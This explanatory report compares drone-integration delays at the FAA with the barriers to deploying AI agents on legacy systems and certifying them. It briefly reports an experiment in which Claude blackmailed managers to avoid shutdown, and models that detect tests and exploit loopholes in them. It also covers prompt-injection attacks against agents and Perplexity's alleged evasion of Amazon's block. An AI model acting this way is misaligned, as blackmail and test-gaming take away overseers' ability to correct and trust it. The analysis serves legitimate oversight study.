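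Their argument about cost is weaker. Beacons on the remaining crewed aircraft might cost less overall than cameras or radar for every drone fleet, and having used the airspace first is not much of a reason to avoid paying. NBAA, which represents business aviation, suggested that if all aircraft shared their positions, the FAA would not need to change the right-of-way rules, because drones could avoid everyone else. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden.

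The FAA's proposal depended partly on cheaper devices that the agency had not yet identified. In a January 2026 notice, it asked the public whether any suitable alternatives to ADS-B Out existed, who made them, and how soon they could be on sale. Wing pointed to an existing product, SkyEcho. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that some commenters expected devices to be available within months of a final framework. If they are right, a workable standard and a reason for pilots to buy the devices could have ended much of the dispute years ago.

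### The state of air traffic control

The FAA's own equipment is also in poor condition. The agency rated most of its air traffic control systems as unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, based on whether it could keep them running. The worst rating means spare parts are scarce and there is too little money for maintenance or updates. GAO singled out 17 critical systems as especially worrying. One was 50 years old, but another was only two, so age was not the only problem. As of May 2024, the FAA planned to finish modernizing 13 of them between 2030 and 2035. It had no modernization project under way for the other four.

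Earlier attempts to modernize the whole system have fallen short. NextGen, which dates from 2003, was supposed to replace a ground-radar system with satellite navigation, automatic position reports and digital communications. By December 2024 it had delivered only 16 percent of its expected benefits, according to an Inspector General's audit described in NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals*.

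In May 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a faster replacement program, and Congress provided $12.5 billion for it that July. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) describes its two phases. In the first, the FAA plans to modernize communications, surveillance, weather and training systems by the end of 2028. By May 2026 it had replaced about half of its 5,170 old copper lines with fiber. The second phase would bring new software for tracking aircraft and managing traffic. It would cost about another $10.2 billion, and the FAA has not set dates for it.

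The FAA's chief technology officer said the agency had three years for work that normally takes 10 to 20, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* (2026). GAO found that the agency had no reliable estimate of the program's full cost and no master schedule to combine its 11,389 project schedules. As a result, the FAA was planning several installations at the same sites, generally without trying to limit the disruption to controllers.

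On November 13, 2026, an upgrade to the FAA's communications network led to a nationwide ground stop, which *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (PBS News, 2026) describes as only the second since the attacks of September 11, 2001. More than 20,000 flights were delayed or canceled. *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports three accounts of the cause. Duffy blamed a router upgrade by the contractor L3Harris, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and the head of the FAA blamed a badly installed fiber line. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the FAA then stopped installing new routers, so the failure also delayed the modernization work.

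Duffy responded by raising his funding request from $30 billion to $50.1 billion. Lawmakers from both parties were skeptical. Senator Tammy Duckworth, whose own estimate of the cost was $48 billion, said that a page-and-a-half letter was not a plan. Senator Ted Cruz objected to spending billions on passenger terminals, which would reportedly receive about $10 billion.

Old radars and copper phone lines at control centers probably explain little of the delay in admitting small drones. Most commercial drone operators fly below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace, where they use no air traffic control services, according to DroneXL. Old aircraft without transmitters are a much bigger obstacle.

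The FAA's equipment matters more for its long-term plan to have every airspace user, including drones, share its position electronically. The FAA expects the first parts to be working by about 2035. ADS-B cannot handle this position sharing alone because its frequencies don't have enough room for the drones, so the plan requires a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. Government researchers are considering cellular networks, and the FAA has paid for work on a small-drone version of the collision avoidance system used on airliners.

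In February 2026 GAO found that the FAA had not decided what specific steps to take or who would be responsible for them. An FAA roadmap shows work on detect and avoid for drones continuing until 2030, but it lists no milestones after 2026. Officials said they had few resources for this work and had put them into the BVLOS rule and waivers. Congress wants a full plan by May 2027. NextGen's record makes the FAA's 2035 date doubtful, and even if the agency meets it, the shared system will arrive 23 years after Congress ordered the FAA to integrate drones.

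### A separate traffic system for drones

Without waiting for the new airspace, the drone industry is working with the FAA and NASA to develop unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), the shared system that keeps drones apart in North Texas. In conventional air traffic control, a controller gives pilots instructions by radio. Under UTM, a drone company sends its planned route and time to a software service, which compares them with other companies' plans. If two flights would come too close, one takes another route or waits. During the flight, the software checks that each drone stays within its planned space.

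When GAO visited the North Texas trial, operators were delivering packages, often under BVLOS waivers, and collecting data on their flights. They had agreed to follow a common technical standard so that their systems could work together. The FAA concluded from the trial that the industry can "effectively self govern" much of setting up and running such a system. This is encouraging, but the companies had chosen to take part and had a strong interest in the trial's success, so the trial is weaker evidence of how a careless or uncooperative operator would behave.

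UTM was easier to build than an upgrade to air traffic control because all its users are new. Drone companies can adopt the same software and have no old aircraft to equip. But because UTM covers only these new users, it solves only part of the problem. The Experimental Aircraft Association, quoted by General Aviation News (2025), described it as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" with no current compatibility with air traffic control technology. UTM can keep delivery drones away from each other but cannot warn them about a glider that is not broadcasting its position.

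UTM shows that newcomers can work around an old system much sooner than anyone can replace it, so a system's age is a poor guide to how long it will delay AI agents. Modernizing air traffic control may take until 2035 or later, but drone companies in Texas already have a working alternative for one part of what they need.

### How much of the delay was technical

DroneXL argues that the right-of-way dispute, rather than bureaucratic drift, held up the final BVLOS rule. The dispute is clearly why the FAA reopened comments in January 2026. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole delay, because the FAA had already missed its deadline to propose a rule before the public could comment on one, although it knew about the pilots' objections from 2022.

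Technology alone does not explain the delay either, since every kind of sensor described above worked well enough for the FAA to approve it somewhere. AOPA says drone companies have struggled to find "cost-effective" ways to detect other aircraft, which suggests that price was a large part of the problem. The government could have shifted the cost away from drone companies by requiring beacons on low-flying aircraft or helping owners buy them. An executive at Reliable Robotics, a company developing uncrewed aircraft, suggested rebates in comments to AIN. A requirement would have angered many pilots, and a subsidy would have needed money from Congress.

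If every low-flying aircraft had carried a reliable beacon since 2016, drones could have detected nearly all of them with existing receivers, and there would have been little reason to fight about right of way. The FAA would still have needed to write standards for the drones and the companies flying them, which would probably have taken several years. If the FAA had instead worked twice as fast with the same aircraft in the air, the rule might have arrived years earlier, but the agency would still have had to decide what to do about aircraft that do not broadcast.

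Old technology made the problem difficult, while a slow regulator and disagreements over who should pay prolonged it. The available evidence does not show exactly how much each contributed to the delay. But the technical part could shrink quickly if someone sold a good beacon for a few hundred dollars, or if the government required one, even with most of the FAA's old computers still in use.

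## How old computer systems slow AI agents, and how agents get round them

Modern software usually has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use to request data or make changes. Many old systems have no API, or have one that can look up a record but not change it. Their designers expected trained employees to do the work at a terminal. An AI agent that needs such a system has to find another way to access it, and often faces more difficulties once it does.

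### A change of address

A hypothetical bank customer, Maria Lopez, moves house and asks the bank to update her address. Her current account is on a mainframe (a large central computer) running software from the 1980s. Her mortgage is on a second system, which the bank acquired when it bought another lender. Her credit card is on a third, which an outside company runs. The bank gives the job to an agent.

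The agent first has to find the customer's records. She is "LOPEZ M" on the mainframe and "Maria Lopez-Garcia" in the mortgage system, and the card system has an old phone number for her. No shared customer number links the three records. A clerk who was unsure would call her, but an agent that guessed wrong could send a stranger's statements to her new house.

The agent also needs permission to change the address. The mainframe gives access to named employees, each with a password and a role. The role that covers address changes also covers refunds and replacement cards, so the bank cannot give the agent one of these powers without the others. If the agent borrows a clerk's login instead, the bank's records will show that the clerk made the change.

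Suppose the bank accepts those risks and its programmers build a link to the mainframe. The agent enters the new address at 2 p.m., but the mainframe processes the day's changes together overnight. When the agent checks five minutes later, it still finds the old address. It might enter the change again, or tell Maria that the update failed.

The mortgage system causes a worse problem. Decades ago, a programmer used the customer's address to identify the insured property, since nearly all borrowers lived in the house they had mortgaged. But Maria has kept her old house and rents it out. When the agent enters her new address, the system moves the insurance to a house the bank has no loan on. The rule exists only in the code. Experienced clerks know to use a different screen for landlords, but nobody has told the agent.

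Finally, the card company accepts address changes only in a file that the bank sends once a day. It also refuses to mail a replacement card for 30 days after an address change, to stop thieves who have taken over an account. If Maria has also asked for a new card, the agent has to order it before it submits the address change.

A current AI model could easily do most of the individual steps. It fails here because it lacks information the bank's employees have picked up over years, and some of the systems cannot confirm a change until the next day.

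Hospitals and government agencies have similar problems. A hospital may keep prescriptions, test results and bills in separate systems from different suppliers. At an event described in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham, an American healthcare group, said the group would rely mainly on agents from its existing software suppliers and build its own only to fill gaps. An agency's rules may be in code that few of its employees can read, as with the Treasury's 59-year-old tax system.

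### What companies say holds them back

Interviews with software developers give the most detailed account of these barriers. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI in software development. They rated each company from 0, where individuals use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves.

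| Level | What the company uses in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistants that help employees write and debug code | 7 |
| 2 | Agents with limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analyzing faults | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents that divide up a larger task under human direction | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | Agents that build or maintain whole programs | 0 |

Four of the companies had experimented with more advanced uses than they were willing to put into production. The researchers found four recurring barriers:

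- Companies kept the necessary information in many separate places, and often had more of it than an agent could use at once.
- Models did poorly with companies' own programming languages, hardware and internal terms.
- Agents' output varied from one run to the next, and automated tests could not establish whether it did what the company wanted.
- Confidentiality rules kept data on the company's premises, which often meant using smaller and less capable models.

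One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". The agent in Maria's bank doesn't have all the information either.

Some companies had partly overcome these barriers. One that used its own languages and hardware gave agents access to a searchable database of its internal documents. Its code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but keeping the database up to date with the changing code took a lot of work. Another company, in a safety-regulated industry, built agents that could assess the risks of malfunctions. It could not rely on them for safety work because it could not document the limits of their behavior.

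The only company at level 3 had all its work on one cloud platform and little old software. This fits the idea that legacy systems hold agents back, but one company is weak evidence, and people still had to check what its agents produced. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, which favored companies already interested in AI. Software development is probably an easy case too, because a developer can run new code to see whether it works, while a bank has no equally quick way to check a customer's address.

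Larger surveys also suggest that few companies had gone far with agents by 2025. Capgemini's *Rise of agentic AI* reports that only 2 percent of organizations had deployed agents at scale, 12 percent had done so at partial scale, 23 percent had launched pilots and 61 percent were exploring the idea. According to its press release (Capgemini, 2025), the consultancy surveyed 1,500 executives in April 2025, all at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that had already started to explore agents. Because the sample left out companies with no interest in agents, the share of all large companies deploying them at scale was presumably lower than 2 percent. But the survey is now 20 months old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

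Later surveys found somewhat more use. In a Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025) in December 2025, 9 percent of organizations said they had fully deployed agents, and about 43 percent of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. Dev Rishi, an executive at the security company Rubrik, spent four months talking to executives from 180 companies. Gerut reports that he found about half were building prototypes and 13 percent were expanding agents across the company, but none had reached what he called autonomous AI. The three results do not form a trend, because each survey sampled different companies and defined deployment differently. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) similarly reports that three-quarters of business leaders this year said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had anything beyond simple chatbots in meaningful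 use.

Surveys disagree about the main barrier, and vendors tend to identify problems that their own products or services address. Capgemini, which advises companies on technology, found that 80 percent lacked mature AI infrastructure. Rishi, whose company sells security products, named security and governance. Denodo, which sells data management software, surveyed 850 executives and found that 67 percent of organizations struggled with data security and access controls (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). All of these problems may be real, but these sources are weak evidence of which matters most.

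Lack of skills was the top obstacle in a British government survey, which had no commercial purpose. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 67 percent of businesses using AI cited limited skills or understanding of what to use it for. Among those not using it, 65 percent cited the lack of a clear business case. Most of the users, though, had adopted simple tools for writing text, which are unlikely to need a connection to a mainframe. The survey is therefore better evidence about ordinary businesses than about banks and hospitals, where old systems matter most. Worries about who would pay for an agent's mistakes also hold some companies back.

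### The newest official figures

Government statistics show AI use rising quickly, but they count any use of AI and do not single out agents.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 25.0 percent of employers were using AI in the survey period that ended on November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. Growth has been slightly faster than businesses expected. In surveys between December and May, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

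Britain has two official surveys. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) questions businesses regularly, and its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) gives the figures for June. Ingham describes the other, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April. The most recent figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), published on November 26.

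| Country and source | Businesses using AI | About a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Census Bureau data from Kent Applied | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) | 17.3% |
| United Kingdom, ONS | 29% (June 2026) | 21% |
| United Kingdom, government telephone survey | 32% (January to April 2026) | 16% |
| Finland, Statistics Finland | 55% (spring 2026) | 38% |

The two British surveys report roughly the same level of use, but one shows it doubling in a year and the other shows it rising by less than half. ONS also has a longer record for businesses with at least ten employees, where use rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026.

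Changes in wording make the American figures hard to compare over longer periods. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The second change appears to have had little effect. Willison's chart shows that an average of 40.7 percent of companies with 250 or more employees used AI in the surveys up to early October, well ahead of smaller companies.

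Businesses that use AI may use very little of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of American businesses with AI used it in three or fewer functions. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still did. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census Bureau paper. Yet the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

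Official surveys of businesses probably also miss some use by employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41 percent of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. Much of the gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Weighted by employment, the Census figure for firms was 32 percent. Some of the remaining gap may come from staff using AI without telling their employers. *AI Adoption Research*, the British government's 2025 survey by DSIT, acknowledged that it could not detect such use.

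The statistics suggest that AI spreads fast when it needs no access to old systems. Anyone can paste text into a chatbot, but far fewer companies have let agents change records in the systems they depend on. Drones spread in a similar way, starting with short flights within the operator's view.

### Using the screen as a person does

An agent can work without an API by operating the same screens as an employee. The agent's software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. The old system receives the same input it would get from a clerk, so its owner does not have to change its code.

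Companies automated screens this way long before AI agents. In robotic process automation, a programmer records a fixed series of clicks for the computer to repeat. These scripts work well until someone moves a button or an unexpected warning appears. An AI agent can look for the button or read the warning.

AI models have become much better at operating ordinary computers. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) tested them with 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model about 12 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model had completed 75 percent of the tasks in a corrected version of the test.

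An agent that scores as well as a human may still be unsafe to leave alone with bank records. If it has a 95 percent chance of updating each of Maria's three records correctly, it will get all three right only about 86 percent of the time, and about one customer in seven will have a wrong address somewhere. Screen access also does not solve the problem of the hidden insurance rule, and it lets the agent do everything the clerk's login allows.

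### Standard connectors

Connectors take more work to set up but give the owner more control. The best known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The owner of a system runs a small program, called a server, that gives agents a list of permitted actions, such as "look up customer" or "change address", and the information each one requires. When an agent chooses an action, the server translates the request into a form the old system accepts.

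A shared standard saves a lot of duplicated work. Connecting 10 different agents to 50 systems could take 500 separate links, but with a standard, developers need to adapt each agent and each system only once, for a total of 60 adaptations.

A connector could solve several problems for Maria's bank. The bank could let the agent change addresses but not issue refunds. The connector could warn the agent that changes take effect overnight, send any landlord's mortgage to a human clerk, and keep a log under the agent's own name. But someone at the bank would have to know about the landlord rule to include it, and the connector would still need to reach the mainframe, even if that meant operating the old screens.

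The standards are developing quickly. MCP's specification was revised in July 2026, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists other tools companies can use to give agents identities, check their permissions and confine them to a restricted part of a computer. According to the paper, these tools can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

A connector allows much better oversight than a borrowed login, but the borrowed login is usually quicker to set up. A company in a hurry may therefore let its agent in through the employees' screens and put off building the connector. The old system then delays the agent very little, but the company is left with poor records of what the agent did.

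### Rewriting the old code

AI agents can also help replace the old system. Rewriting a large program used to be so slow and risky that companies often put it off for decades, but in 2026 a few engineers showed that agents could do much of the work.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and Anthropic's Claude converted it in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun.

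GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI cost at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

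Banks have begun to use AI on much older code, though more cautiously. In January 2025, Morgan Stanley introduced DevGen.AI, a tool built on OpenAI's models that turns programs in old languages such as COBOL into plain-English descriptions. The bank's developers then use the descriptions to write new programs. Morgan Stanley told The Wall Street Journal that the tool had reviewed nine million lines of code by June and saved, by the bank's own estimate, 280,000 hours of work (*How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems*, 2025). That estimate implies that a developer would otherwise have reviewed about 32 lines an hour, which is slow but believable for code that nobody fully understands.

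Plain-English descriptions are useful even to a bank that never replaces its mainframe. An AI model that read all of the mortgage system's code could find the rule that ties insurance to the customer's address. The bank could then warn its agents about the rule, or build it into a connector.

Bun was a much easier program to replace than a payments system would be. Its large set of automated tests, written in JavaScript and TypeScript, could run on both the old version and the new one. When a test failed, the agent could change the code and try again within minutes, without customers noticing. Sumner, who had created the original program, could also judge whether the new one behaved properly.

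A bank replacing its payments software may have few such tests. It can ask an AI model to write some, but tests based on the old code will show only what that code does. Someone still has to decide which oddities are mistakes and which ones other systems rely on. Small differences also matter, because COBOL programs typically calculate money in exact decimals, and a new program that rounds interest slightly differently could produce millions of wrong balances.

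The bank must also move its customers without stopping payments. TSB, a British bank, tried to move all its customers to a new system over one weekend in April 2018. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the data transferred successfully but the new system failed immediately, leaving many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

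A safer method is to run both systems side by side, compare their results every day and move customers across in small groups. AI can speed up the comparison, and engineers can replay old transactions to find problems early. A careful bank would still want to watch the new system handle a real month-end, and probably a real year-end, because some programs run only at year-end. Even if the code takes weeks to write, it could be a year or more before the bank is confident enough to switch off the old system.

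### When owners keep agents out

The owner of an old system may not want outside agents in it, even if they could easily get in. Before AI agents, budgeting services such as Mint asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as the customers and copied their balances and transactions from the bank's web pages. In November 2015, The Wall Street Journal reported that banks including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had interrupted the services' access. Banks cited security and the load on their computers, but supporters of the services suspected that the banks also wanted to hold back competitors.

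In 2017, JPMorgan and Intuit, which then owned Mint, eventually agreed to move customers' data through an API so that customers no longer had to hand over their passwords. In 2025, JPMorgan demanded payment for this access. By November, CNBC reported, it had reached agreements with the companies behind more than 95 percent of the requests for its customers' data.

Those services were not AI agents, and they mostly just read information. Banks have more reason to object to an agent that can move money. When an agent logs in with a customer's password from an unfamiliar computer and makes a payment, it looks to the bank much like a thief.

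In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, and accused it of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Amazon's complaint, Amazon had blocked the agent that August, and within a day Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose an agent to shop for them.

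An owner's refusal to let agents use a system can outlast a technical obstacle, since better AI does not remove it. But the refusal works only while the owner can tell agents from people, and it may have little to do with safety. A bank that blocks agents to protect its income will probably let them in when someone offers to pay, even if nobody has learned to supervise them.

### Why agents have an easier way in than drones

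The main technical obstacle for drone companies was the lack of transmitters on other people's aircraft, which they could not fix. AI agents can help overcome the obstacle they face, old computer systems, by writing connectors, reading undocumented code and helping to replace old programs. As models improve, connecting agents to these systems gets easier, and nothing similar happened with drones.

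Agents can also use the same screens as employees, which they can read well enough to take a clerk's place at the terminal. Every system that employees use has these screens, and its owner cannot remove them without stopping the employees' work. The equivalent way into the airspace was "see and avoid", in which pilots look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, but a drone with no pilot on board could not do this.

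In one respect, though, companies using agents are like drone companies, which had to keep paying observers. All four of the level 2 companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied had people check their agents' work, and one required two people for each code review. The researchers expect this checking to become harder to sustain as agents produce more. But while a drone company needed the FAA's permission to fly without observers, a company using agents can often stop checking their work unless a regulator or customer requires it.

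## Certification, and why AI agents fit it badly

Regulators can insist that people check an agent's work. In industries where mistakes kill people, they usually set their conditions in advance, through certification.

Motorcycle helmets show how certification differs from standards, company testing and waivers. A standard specifies how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. In company testing, the manufacturer hits its own helmets to see whether they pass. In Europe, a public authority must then approve each model before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its helmets comply, and the government tests some of them later. People call both systems "certification", but only the European one makes the manufacturer wait for someone else's decision. A waiver is an exemption from a rule, as when a state lets riders in a slow parade go without helmets.

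### Approving the aircraft and the company

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It has a long published list of requirements for airliners, but many of them make no sense for a drone, which has no seats or emergency exits. The FAA therefore has to settle the requirements for each new kind of drone before it can test anything. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2023), for example, proposes criteria for a single model, Asylon's DroneSentry, and asks for public comment.

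Such criteria rely heavily on test flights. The drone must fly for a set number of hours without crashing, going out of control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing in the wrong place. Matternet's M2 delivery drone earned its type certificate in September 2022, after an evaluation that the company said took four years.

Makers of air taxis have had similar trouble. In August, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quoted a speaker's remark that "no one has a type certificated (TC) aircraft yet". Executives had complained at a hearing that they could not tell which standards would apply to new designs. A Transportation Department audit, described by the aviation journalist Daleo, found that years of internal strife and poor communication at the FAA had caused unnecessary delays.

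Most small drones did not go through this process, because the 2016 small-drone rule does not require a type certificate. Makers of some heavier drones, including crop sprayers, obtained exemptions. Design certification was slow, but it applied to only a small part of the fleet.

A company that delivers packages over long distances also has to become an air carrier under Part 135, the rule for charter airlines. The FAA examines its managers, manuals, training and maintenance, then watches it operate. By mid-2025 the agency had certified six drone delivery companies this way. McNabb reported that the average processing time had fallen from 2.5 years to between six and eight months.

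The first applications probably took longer partly because the FAA had to work out how rules for charter pilots apply to an aircraft with nobody on board. It could reuse that work for later applications, so the wait for a first certificate is a poor guide to how long later ones will take. However, six companies are too few for a reliable average, and later applicants may have been better prepared.

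The FAA's unclear guidance on advanced flights also slowed companies down. In GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023), more than half of 15 industry representatives complained about the guidance, and some had received conflicting information from different FAA offices.

### What the new drone rule would change

Part 108, the proposed rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), would replace much of this with something closer to the American system for helmets. The FAA (2025) calls its approach "performance-based", meaning the rule would specify what a drone must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer.

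| What needs approval | Current rules | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Type certificate or exemption, but neither for most small drones | Manufacturer's declaration that the design meets industry standards, which the FAA accepts or rejects |
| Company | Waiver, exemption or air carrier certificate | Permit for lower-risk flights, operating certificate for higher-risk ones |
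| Person overseeing the flight | FAA pilot certificate | Company training, with no FAA certificate |

The manufacturer would test its own aircraft against standards written by industry committees. If the FAA agreed that the aircraft complied, it would grant what Flying calls an "airworthiness acceptance". The FAA would still thoroughly review companies with large fleets or heavy drones. The agency sees no need for pilot certificates because it expects the flights to be mostly autonomous, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025).

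NBAA (2025), the business aviation group, objected that some of the necessary standards do not yet exist, and wanted the FAA to keep its current process. If NBAA is right, manufacturers could still be waiting for the standards committees after the rule takes effect. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* notes that it is unclear who would independently check the manufacturers' declarations. CSIS adds that the proposal gives little guidance on maintenance.

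The FAA has a precedent in light sport aircraft, whose makers it has allowed since 2004 to declare that their designs meet industry standards. But a person supervising a drone from an office is not endangered by its defects, and so has less reason to look for them than a pilot sitting in the aircraft.

Part 108 would partly make up for the lighter approval by requiring more reporting afterwards. Operators would have to tell the FAA about losses of control, security breaches and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage, and manufacturers would have to keep records of their tests and design changes. This could give the FAA better information about how drones behave in service, but much of it would arrive after the drones were already flying.

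In June 2026 the FAA also proposed reducing the time and cost of certifying large aircraft such as airliners, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. Governments can choose to shorten certification delays, just as they can shorten the wait for waivers.

### How aviation software gets approved

Aviation regulators generally expect software on an aircraft to follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It has five levels, based on how much damage a failure could do. At the highest, a failure could destroy the aircraft.

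Suppose an airliner needs a program that warns the pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up. The engineers first write a requirement that the warning sound when the wheels are up, the aircraft is below 500 feet and the engines are at low power. They then write the code and record which lines carry out that requirement. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement calls for, the engineers must justify or remove it.

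Next, engineers test the program. At the highest level, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which they can do with four tests. In one, all three conditions are true and the warning sounds. In each of the others, one condition is false and the warning stays silent. Anyone who repeats the tests will get the same results. The certificate applies to that version of the program, and if the engineers change the program, they have to work out which parts to check again.

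The certification method depends on requirements that people can write down in advance, code that reviewers can trace to those requirements, tests that give the same result every time, and a product that stays the same after approval.

### Why agents do not fit this method

An agent's job is often too open-ended for a complete list of requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It might have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and for many applicants no single decision would be correct. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and consistent.

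People also fail to anticipate how an agent might pursue its goal. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they canceled the plan. An engineer writing requirements for an email assistant probably wouldn't think to prohibit blackmail.

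Tracing is even harder because training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine what a language model does. A reviewer cannot identify which numbers implement a particular rule or remove those that serve no purpose.

An agent can also give different answers to the same request. Developers can reduce this randomness, but a small change in wording may still change the answer. Testers can measure how often the agent fails, but they need a very large number of tests when failures have to be rare. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a hospital's agent gets fewer than one medicine order in 10,000 wrong, the tester would need about 30,000 orders without a mistake. At 40 orders a day, that would take more than two years. Testing on simulated orders would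 be much quicker, but its usefulness would depend on how realistic the simulation is.

Aviation has a stricter target. Failures that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. Nobody can test that much, so aviation regulators rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, and much of that evidence does not exist for a language model.

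Test results may also be misleading, because an AI model, unlike a jet engine, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

Even an honestly run test covers only the situations that the tester thought of. Agents routinely read web pages, emails and documents, and any of these can contain text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,054 such attacks, which succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent using GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but a tester still cannot list every document that an agent might read.

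### What regulators and engineers have tried

Regulators have made more progress with simpler kinds of machine learning. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward, and proposed starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance the same year. Under it, a developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, tests the trained model on new data and then freezes it. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet those that act without human supervision.

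In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved mathematically that some of the neural networks in a collision avoidance system for drones would behave correctly across whole ranges of inputs. The system, an experimental version of ACAS Xu, used 45 small networks. Each took five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and chose one of five pieces of advice, such as "turn left". Similar proofs for an office agent are far out of reach, because its input can be any text and nobody has a precise definition of correct behavior.

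Another approach is to leave the complicated system uncertified and have a simple, certified program enforce its limits. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a method for aircraft. If the complicated software would take the drone outside its permitted area, the simple program takes over. A hospital could use a conventional program to reject any order above the maximum dose, and engineers could trace and test that program in the usual way. This seems the most promising route for agents, although the dose check would not catch an order for the wrong medicine at a permitted dose.

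Engineers outside aviation have run into the same difficulties. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior engineers at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. All were exploring AI for embedded software, which runs inside physical products. The companies had no established way to certify what AI agents produced, which Sun and Staron call a "certification gap". One engineer said they needed to certify the agents, but "it's unclear how to do that when models keep changing".

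Record-keeping was a particular worry. Companies in industries such as car making may have to support a product for ten years or more. They can store a copy of the compiler (the program that turns code into something a machine can run) and reuse it a decade later, but many companies get their AI models from an outside supplier, which can change or withdraw them at any time. One engineer said that their company should record its prompts and model versions but had no process for doing so.

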